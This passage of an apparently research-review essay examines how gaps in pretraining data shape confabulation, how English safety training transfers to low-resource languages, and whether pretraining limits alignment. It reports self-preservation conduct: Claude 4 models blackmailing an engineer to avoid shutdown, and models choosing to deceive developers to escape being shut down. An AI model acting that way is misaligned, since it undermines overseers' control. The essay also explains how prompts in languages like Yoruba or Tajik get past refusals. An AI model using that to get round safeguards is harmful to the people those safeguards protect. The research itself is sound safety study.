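| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 70% | 94% | 95% | 62% |

The kinds of failure are better evidence of what the corpora covered badly than the differences between fields, since a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a failure. On research questions without search, 28 percent of GPT-5.2's claims had a bad reference, but 74 percent had content that the source didn't support. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while details appear mostly in the full text. A model may therefore recognise a paper without knowing what is in it, which is when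 the familiarity mechanism should fail.

Models that know about the same amount can give false answers at very different rates if one abstains more often. In KGHaluBench, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly, but Llama confabulated on 30 percent and Gemma on 59 percent, because Llama declined far more often. An investigator who counted only false answers would wrongly conclude that Gemma's corpus had many more gaps than Llama's.

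Declining more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining answers more reliable. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted nonexistent software packages in the output of five models. GPT-5.4-mini refused 32 percent of the prompts and had the smallest share of responses with an invented package (2.2 percent). But of the packages it mentioned, 5.0 percent were invented, the highest share of the five. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, 3.6 percent, about the same as the best model in a 2024 study.

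### Does abstention carry over to other subjects?

Several results suggest that abstention can carry over between subjects. Ferrando and colleagues found features that worked for films and cities as well as basketball players. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether a model should answer, based on the model's internal activity. The program was right 12 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning, and the gains extended to benchmarks it wasn't trained on. In Fan and colleagues' short questions, whether the item was real seemed to matter much more than the field.

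Abstention may not carry over even between two questions about the same term. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether an invented term existed, it treated the term as real 6 percent of the time, but when they asked what the term meant, it supplied a meaning 42 percent of the time. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on the second question, at 37 percent.

Training a model further on a subject doesn't reliably help it abstain there. The medical model MedGemma made up answers about nonexistent medical terms 47 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the general Gemma model. Two specialised versions of Mistral made up answers more often, with rates rising from 67 to 76 percent on medical terms and from 64 to 90 percent on legal ones. Learning unfamiliar facts during specialisation could have caused the increases, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, but Jung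 and Gonen didn't test the cause.

The teacher in Brittany could check whether her author's name triggers the false answers. In separate conversations, she would ask about invented titles attributed to the real author and to invented authors. If the model describes the first group but usually declines to describe the second, it is probably responding to the author's name, and its corpus probably contained something about the author. She would need to try many titles, because current models describe nonexistent things too often for a few answers to prove much.

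## Does safety training carry over to languages the corpus barely covered?

Safety training carries over only partly to languages the corpus barely covered. Small open models that refuse nearly all harmful requests in English often fail to refuse most of them in Yoruba or Tajik. Languages give the most direct test of whether thin pretraining data limits alignment training, because their shares of a corpus vary widely while most safety training is in English. But poor safety in a language is weaker evidence of thin pretraining data than it seems, because safety data is scarce in the same languages and a model's answers are hard to grade when it writes the language badly.

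### English training and toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, measured how well English training against toxic text carries over to other languages. They trained base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the harmless continuation more probable relative to the toxic one. They then tested the models on about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and scored 25 short continuations per prompt with an automatic toxicity detector.

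Before training, mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8 percent of prompts, averaged across the languages. After training, it did so for 3.9 percent. Larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B's rate, for example, fell only from 64.2 to 20.1 percent, probably because the researchers trained under 2 percent of the weights in models of that size.

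They also found a likely reason why English examples were enough. Of mGPT's 196,608 neurons (units that respond to particular patterns in the input), 36 promoted toxic words and were active on toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons promoted words of similar meaning in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in many of the other languages activated them too. After the English training, they responded less in every language. Turning down these 36 neurons without any training cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

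Training a model to avoid toxic text probably transfers across languages more easily than training it to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which refusal training in English carried over poorly, even to Chinese.

### Matching sentences to English

The improvement varied between languages, and Li and colleagues could partly predict it from how similarly the model represented each language and English. They measured this in four steps:

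1. Take 200 toxic prompts that exist in both English and the other language.
2. Run them through the model and record its internal state for each prompt at every layer.
3. For each prompt in the other language, find the English prompt with the most similar state.
4. Count how often this is the correct translation, and average the results over the layers.

The more often mGPT matched a language's prompts correctly, the more its toxicity in that language fell, with toxicity measured as the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

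Matching should predict transfer better than the amount of text does, because a neuron responds to the model's internal state rather than directly to the language. If a Korean insult and its English translation produce similar states, training that reduces a neuron's activation on the English insult will also reduce it on the Korean one. More Korean text helps only to the extent that it makes the states more similar, and a shared alphabet, shared vocabulary and similar grammar also affect that similarity. A language with little text in the corpus but a well-covered close relative could therefore match English better than a language with more text that resembles nothing else in the corpus.

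Li and colleagues didn't test whether matching or the amount of text better explains the improvement, and the two are hard to separate in their results. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also had the fewest pretraining tokens of the 17 languages. The best-matched languages were Romance and Germanic ones, which resemble English and have plenty of text. None of the 17 was a truly low-resource language, because the toxicity detector didn't support any.

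Matching is practical for outsiders because it requires the model's weights but not its corpus. A colleague of the teacher in Brittany could test an open-weight model with 200 Breton sentences and their English translations. A low score would suggest that English safety training carries over poorly to Breton. It wouldn't show whether the cause was too little Breton text or the differences between the two languages.

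### Refusal directions in four African languages

For refusals, researchers have looked for a similar link inside the model. They average the model's states at the end of many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

The result, *r*, is called the refusal direction. Earlier work on English found that whether a model refuses depends largely on its activity along this one direction.

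Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated this difference in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also wrote versions in more natural local wording. The researchers then measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

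retained share = 100 × (*r*₁ · *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ · *r*₁)

*r*₁ is the English direction, *r*₂ is the other language's direction, and the dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If *r*₁ were (4, 3) and *r*₂ were (2, −1), the retained share would be (8 − 3) ÷ 25, or 20 percent. A negative share means harmful prompts in that language move the state slightly away from refusal.

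| Language | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

These figures are for the corrected translations, and the local wording gave similar results. Eleven of the 12 pairs retained less than 10 percent, and half of them were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili.

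It is harder to judge how low these numbers are. Oppong and colleagues had no well-covered language other than English to compare with, so we don't know what share French would retain by the same method. Their harmless prompts in the African languages also came from different collections than the English ones (for Twi, a set of English–Twi translations). The subtraction may have captured differences between the collections as well as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The retained share describes the geometry of a model's internal states, not its answers.

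They did make a rough check on behaviour. On average, the models had only about a 1 percent probability of beginning their answer with any of a list of standard refusals, in English or in the language of the prompt. The check would miss a refusal worded differently or written in a third language.

AfriqueQwen is a model that its developers pretrained further on African languages, but harmful prompts in those languages still formed separate clusters from harmful English ones. This result can't show whether the extra pretraining helps safety training carry over, because AfriqueQwen has had no safety training and complied with harmful requests in English too. A better test would give the same English safety training to AfriqueQwen and to an otherwise similar model without the extra African text, and then compare their refusals in Hausa.

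### Where languages do share refusals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages, and that the English direction also controlled refusals in the others. But most of these languages have plenty of text, and the models already refused most harmful requests in them.

Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82.9 percent of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9 percent in English. The amount of text doesn't explain all the differences, since the same model failed on 25.0 percent in Japanese but only 10.0 percent in Thai, which has much less text online. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises earlier, when the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Outside English, models often represent the two so similarly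 that the signal to refuse is weak, even when its direction is right.

Ivanova (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026) added three languages and tested a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights to find out whether Yoruba was a special case. The resource class in the table rates how much data exists for a language, on a standard scale from 0 to 5. The separation score measures how clearly the model's states distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

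| Language | Resource class | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The model refused less often in languages from lower resource classes, although Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian. Strengthening the English refusal signal inside the model reduced failures to refuse to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. Belarusian may benefit from being close to Russian. Tajik is close to Persian but uses Cyrillic, which could make it harder for a model to connect the two.

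These results are more consistent with each other than the papers' titles suggest. Languages in which the model already refuses reliably seem to share a refusal direction, and the connection is weaker for languages with less available text. The separation score is a less dependable guide. In Wang and colleagues' test of Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German, though the model refused far more often in German.

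### Training in one language at a time

Developers seldom publish which languages their safety training used, so comparing finished models can't show how much of their safety came from English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) controlled the training languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with Llama models that no longer refused, then trained them with DPO on refusals in chosen languages. The table shows the average share of harmful responses to 1,400 test prompts per language. The six larger languages include English, and the six smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

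| Refusal training | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. That is true of the 70B model, which still gave harmful responses to 20 percent of the Slovenian prompts. But English training removed about 87 percent of that model's harmful responses in the smaller languages, so most of the effect carried over. In the 8B model, English training alone worked better in those languages than training in all 12, possibly because the model then often answered in English. The share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly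 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Two features of the design make the results hard to interpret. Training in all 12 languages used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone, which may partly explain its advantage in the 70B model. Meta had also given these models safety training, which someone later disabled. The old refusals may have survived, as unlearned knowledge can, and a few thousand English examples may have restored them rather than taught them from scratch. Li and colleagues' experiment is less open to this second problem because it used base models.

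The researchers also trained the 8B model on single languages, and report better transfer between related ones, such as Polish and Czech. After training in Czech, the model gave harmful responses to 3.9 percent of Polish prompts, compared with 20.3 percent after Lithuanian and 33.0 percent after Latvian. But training in English (2.0 percent) or French (2.3 percent) worked better than training in Czech. The model's proficiency in the language of the safety training may therefore matter more than how closely that language is related to the target. Ivanova's results are consistent with this, since the refusal directions she calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect in any language.

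### Shared parts inside the model

If safety transfers through parts of the model that languages share, the amount of sharing should predict how safe the model is in each language. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for chains of neurons across layers that are active when a model refuses. Responses were safer to begin with in languages whose chains overlapped more with the English ones.

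They then trained only the weights in these chains, less than 1 percent of the model. On one set of harmful prompts in five languages, Gemma 2 9B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 12.3 to 2.3 percent, and its rate in Bengali fell from 20.3 to 4.1 percent. The model needed no further pretraining on Bengali text. So at least in that case, the corpus contained enough Bengali for the model to refuse properly, but the model hadn't linked Bengali requests to the refusals it had learned.

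English may not be the natural centre of such a network. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared features associated with harmful and harmless answers in eight languages across three models. English was the most isolated language in all three. The amount of overlap between languages varied by model. In Qwen2.5, Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese had many features in common. In two of the models, sharing was strongest in the middle layers, although the safety features were most informative in the late layers.

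This seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the five strongest features in each language, so they could easily have missed weaker features shared with English. All eight of their languages also have a good deal of text, so the study can't show what happens in a language like Twi.

### Safety data is scarce in the same languages

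A language with little ordinary text usually has little safety data too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, attributes poor safety in these languages to uneven pretraining coverage and a lack of examples of preferred answers by native speakers. It also lists poor transfer inside the model and tests that overlook local kinds of harm. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Tajik, any of these could be responsible, and a ranking of languages by failure rate can't show which.

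The best way to separate the effect of sparse pretraining data from that of sparse safety data is to hold the safety data constant. Li and colleagues used only English safety examples, so differences among the other 16 languages had to come from something other than their safety data. In a stronger version, researchers could pretrain several copies of a small model on corpora that differ only in how much Breton they contain, give every copy the same English safety training, and compare their refusals in Breton.

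Adding text in a neglected language can make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training a finished model on a new language weakened its safety, even though all the new text was harmless. A developer who fills a gap this way may need to repeat the safety training. Weak refusals in a language can therefore result from later training on that language, as well as from too little text in it.

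### When a model is too weak to grade

A model that barely knows a language may respond to a harmful request in it with nonsense. Nonsense is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and graders disagree about how to count it. Suppose we send 100 harmful requests to a model before and after its developer adds text in the language. Grader A counts everything except a refusal as harmful, while grader B counts only answers that would help the requester, so only grader A counts nonsense as harmful.

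| Model | Refusals | Nonsense | Harmful answers | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 70 | 10 | 80% | 10% |
| After | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 45% |

The model has become safer by grader A's count but much more dangerous by grader B's. Real graders can differ even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded answers to harmful requests in low-resource languages and got a harmful rate of 96.0 percent from one automatic grader and 2.7 percent from another. Many of the answers were only translations of the request into English.

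Wang et al. and Ivanova counted the way grader A does, so their high figures for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik may include many nonsense answers. Ivanova also reports a stricter measure for Belarusian. The model failed to refuse about 24 percent of the prompts in that language but gave harmful answers to only 16 percent.

People who read the language can also disagree about what a model understood. Oppong and colleagues present one of Mistral's Swahili answers as proof that the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied anyway, but the comment printed under the same example describes the model's understanding as limited. In another case, Qwen2.5 gave no harmful answer to a Twi question, but safety training had nothing to do with that. The model replied in French, apologised, and guessed that the question was in Wolof.

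A tester can reduce this problem by first asking harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language. If the model answers those sensibly but doesn't refuse harmful requests, the failure probably concerns safety. If it fails on both, the tester can conclude little about whether safety training carried over.

### Newer and larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and size clearly affects the results. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 35 percent of Latvian prompts, and the 70B version to 6 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful responses to at most 2 percent of prompts in each of the 12 languages. Its refusals were almost always the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request.

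A low rate on such tests doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which the same OpenAI model, tested in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. Training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't necessarily prevent this dangerous confabulation, because asking whether a product is safe is a reasonable question.

Current frontier models understand small languages much better than the models in these studies. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Yoruba has the lowest scores, but they still range from 87.0 to 98.5 percent, compared with 97.4 to 99.5 percent for German. These scores measure ability, though, and Miao and colleagues' results show that a model can understand a language without reliably refusing harmful requests in it. When Anthropic tested how Claude Mythos Preview responds to harmful requests, it found minimal differences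 between seven languages. But even those with the least text were languages like Hindi and Korean, so we can infer little about how the model behaves in Yoruba, and even less about Breton.

Even among well-covered languages, a model's behavior can vary for reasons other than missing text. The Decoder describes an Anthropic analysis in which Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and was more rigorous in English and Russian, questioning assumptions and correcting details more. So if the teacher found that a model was gentler or less critical in Breton than in French, she couldn't conclude that a shortage of Breton text caused the difference. The model may have learned different manners from the Breton text in its training corpus.

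## Do gaps in pretraining limit what alignment training can teach?

Gaps in pretraining can limit what alignment training teaches, but they don't seem to cause most of the alignment failures that researchers have studied closely. Reinforcement learning has little to reward if a pretrained model almost never produces the wanted behaviour, though developers can usually solve this by first training the model on examples of it. Anthropic mostly attributed the best-documented failure of a commercial assistant to limited alignment data. The pretraining corpus probably still shaped what the model did in situations that data didn't cover.

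Researchers can't search a corpus for a behaviour the way they can for a name, so they have mostly made a behaviour rare or common on purpose, in the corpus or in the pretrained model, and then studied how later training could change it.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a pretrained model already gives to the responses that later training wants. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by its absence. They take a response at random from the kind of text in the corpus and compare its probability there, *p*, with the probability the model gives it, *q*. For a budget of *N* attempts,

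uncovered share = probability that *p* ÷ *q* ≥ *N*

Suppose writers in the corpus respond to some question by admitting ignorance 2 percent of the time, and the model does so 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio is 20, so this response is uncovered with 16 attempts but covered with 32.

In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* responses and a grader keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that this method works if and only if the uncovered share is small. Researchers think reinforcement learning needs some form of coverage too, but they understand that case less well.

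The average next-token penalty, which pretraining minimises, can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose model A gives every response in the corpus half its proper probability and assigns the other half of the total probability to nonsense. Model B is almost perfect on responses that make up 95 percent of the corpus, but gives the remaining 5 percent a ten-thousandth of their proper probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
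|---|---|---|
| Average extra penalty per response, compared with a perfect model | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Uncovered share with 16 attempts | 0% | 5% |

Model B has the lower penalty, but model A is the better one to start from if the behaviour a developer wants is in that last 5 percent. The penalty is an average, so it doesn't show when a model does very badly on a small part of the corpus, and a behavioural gap usually involves only a small part.

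The average is even less useful for long responses. Penalties add up token by token, so small errors per token add up to a large one over a long response. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the total extra penalty grew in proportion to length, while the uncovered share hardly changed. During training, the penalty kept falling even when coverage got worse.

None of this helps if the corpus lacks good responses, and Chen and colleagues assume that it has some. Their reasoning also suggests why rare behaviours are most at risk of being uncovered. If 2 percent of all responses in the corpus are uncovered, those could all be good ones. That would be a fifth of the good responses if 10 percent of the corpus's responses are good, and all of them if only 2 percent are.

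Nobody can calculate the uncovered share for a real corpus, since *p* is unknown. The practical substitute is to sample many responses from the model and count how many show the wanted behaviour.

### When there is nothing to reward

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to get a model to admit, in Breton, that it doesn't know a novel, and the model makes a batch of 16 attempts at each prompt. If the wanted behaviour has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in a batch is

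1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If the behaviour has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each attempt, it appears in about 15 percent of these 16-attempt batches, or roughly 1,500 batches over 10,000 prompts. If the chance is 0.001 percent, it appears in about 0.016 percent of batches, or one or two over the same number of prompts. In the remaining batches, all 16 attempts score zero, so training does not favour any of them over the others.

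In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a behaviour whose probability they could measure exactly, writing a particular film quotation. They trained four models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for producing the full quotation. They also fine-tuned copies of each model on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples contained the quotation, then gave those copies the same reinforcement learning.

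| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Fine-tuned first, before RL | Fine-tuned first, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

Despite its size, the largest model failed completely because it never produced the quotation. Copies of all four models trained to avoid the quotation also stayed at zero. But the fine-tuned copies show that a developer can easily get past this obstacle. Post-training usually begins with imitation, which doesn't depend on the model first producing the behaviour by itself.

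Giving partial credit can also get around this limit. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for coming close to the quotation, the model eventually produced it almost half the time. They also tried a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9 percent of attempts. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2 percent, whereas giving credit for five intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2 percent.

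These two tasks suggest that success depends on more than starting probability. A probability of about 3.5 percent was enough for near-perfect results with the quotation, but a slightly higher one led to little improvement in mathematics. It's hard to say why from only one quotation and one problem, tested on different models. Partial credit also requires a grader who can recognise progress towards the right answer. For the Breton novel, that might be someone who reads Breton and gives higher scores to answers with fewer invented details.

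### Having the parts but not the whole

A model can have every part of a skill and still never combine the parts. In Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end (12345 becomes 23451), and the other adds three to the first digit (12345 becomes 42345). The test was to apply two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. Qu varied what the models practised first, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

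| Practised before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on moving / adding alone | Full solutions before | Full solutions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Moving only, plus 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% | 17.2% |

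The model could perform both operations perfectly, but this did not help reinforcement learning until the model sometimes combined them. A hundred examples were enough for it to start combining them.

A Gemma model seemed to be an exception to the rule. It had been trained on each operation separately and solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, but it scored 47.6 percent after reinforcement learning. Qu then found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once. A few chance successes can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to teach a behaviour, and a test can easily miss them.

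The model in the last row of the table scored zero when asked only to add, yet it used addition correctly in some full solutions. Testing a skill directly can therefore make it seem missing when the model can use it in another setting.

Conduct may also be made up of parts. A model could have learned from its corpus that forging records is wrong, and separately how to edit a company's files, but never have combined the two by refusing to forge a record during a task. Qu's experiments used toy problems and models with under 2 billion weights, so this is only an analogy, but it fits a failure Anthropic found in its own models, described below.

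### Changing what the corpus contains about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it behaves as an AI system. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model's data was ordinary web text, and another's was the same text with most discussion of AI removed (about 9 percent of the pretraining data). The other two models got ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

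The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which was bad but tempting, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
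|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement in the last row is large, and it carried over to questions that no document had been written for. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from writing on AI safety, so the second set doesn't test generalization very far. The other rows are harder to interpret because guessing would give 50 percent, so scores of 45 and 51 percent may mean that those models had hardly any preference.

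Removing text about AI helped, so gaps in a corpus don't always do harm. Adding good examples helped much more, which suggests that the ordinary corpus had too few examples of AI systems resisting temptation. But Tice and colleagues didn't count such examples, and the new documents may have helped by outweighing the bad examples rather than by filling a gap.

All four models then had the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. This difference after identical alignment training is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining can limit what alignment training achieves.

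However, this post-training was a weak test of whether alignment training can make up for gaps in pretraining. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests from users, while the evaluation concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why the model trained on good examples got slightly worse during post-training. Safety data about deception and power-seeking might have helped the other models do as well as that one.

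Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without rebuilding a corpus. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples appeared throughout pretraining. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 points.

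### When removing bad text makes training harder

Filtering pretraining data can keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, but it may be harder to train a model out of a bad behaviour if its pretraining data contained few examples of that behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

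| Method applied after pretraining | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a "toxicity" direction while it writes. The toxic text made the untreated model worse but every treated model better. The improvement was large for preference training and steering, and slight for fine-tuning on general instructions.

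Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 that it shares its direction completely with another. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as they added examples. If toxicity shares its direction with something harmless, pushing the model away from one damages the other. With more toxic text, the model can separate them.

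In the larger models, training on toxic text made simple classifiers slightly more accurate at detecting toxicity from internal activity, by about one percentage point on average. That seems too small to explain such a large improvement in steering, although Li and colleagues point out that accuracy rose more in the parts of the model where the classifiers were most accurate, and steering uses only those parts.

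The benefit shrank once toxic text made up more than 10 or 15 percent of the corpus, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The clean corpus had unusually little toxic text, so most developers may already have enough in theirs without adding any. The models were trained on little more than 20 billion tokens, and the best share of toxic text could be quite different for a large model.

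Tice and colleagues saw something similar. After post-training, their model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest the same explanation, that early exposure made the behaviour easier to target later. But when they added such documents in other ways, the harm lasted through post-training, so relying on the effect would be risky for a developer.

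### The rival explanation

Alignment could also fail on subjects that pretraining covered well, because the alignment data covered them poorly. For example, a model may be pretrained on millions of pages about office politics, blackmail and computer security, but have no alignment examples in which an assistant uses a company's email system on its own.

If pretraining limits what alignment training can teach, the same alignment data should work better after the pretraining corpus changes, as it did in both Tice et al. and Li et al. If the alignment data is the limit, better alignment data should work on the same pretrained model.

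Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a case with evidence for both. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three possible causes: alignment training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities caused it as a side effect, or safety training left gaps where the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely responsible, partly because further reinforcement learning made the behaviour less common.

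Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been conversations with users, without tools. When the researchers kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and varied the system prompts more, scores on the dilemmas improved faster. The pretraining corpus was the same in both cases and the added tools taught no new facts or values, which suggests the problem was too little variety in the alignment data rather than a gap in pretraining.

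Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test, in which the assistant always behaved well, lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant's responses also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem worked as well as training on 28 times as many near copies of the test, and also improved results on broader audits. The researchers found that training on near copies could lower the measured rate without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

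Other results point to the corpus. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. So they trained models on machine-written documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents resembled pretraining text and the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

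The coverage argument doesn't explain this failure. A model that behaves badly 22 percent of the time behaves acceptably the other 78 percent, so reinforcement learning has plenty of acceptable responses to reward. The same is probably true of many failures in small languages. Even the model that refused only 8 percent of harmful requests in Tajik would produce at least one refusal in about three quarters of batches of 16 attempts, so training in Tajik would have had some refusals to reward.

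Post-training alone can also do much to correct alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Nobody changed the pretraining, so the target models must already have had most of what they needed to improve. However, existing benchmarks measure these failures well, and a developer can't write alignment data for a problem it hasn't noticed.

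Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect this if alignment data covered too few situations, but also if pretraining had given the model separate habits for separate situations, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which explanation is right.

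### Comparing 25 corpora

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest check on the role of pretraining. They used one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different corpora, three times on each. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse the same set of harmful requests.

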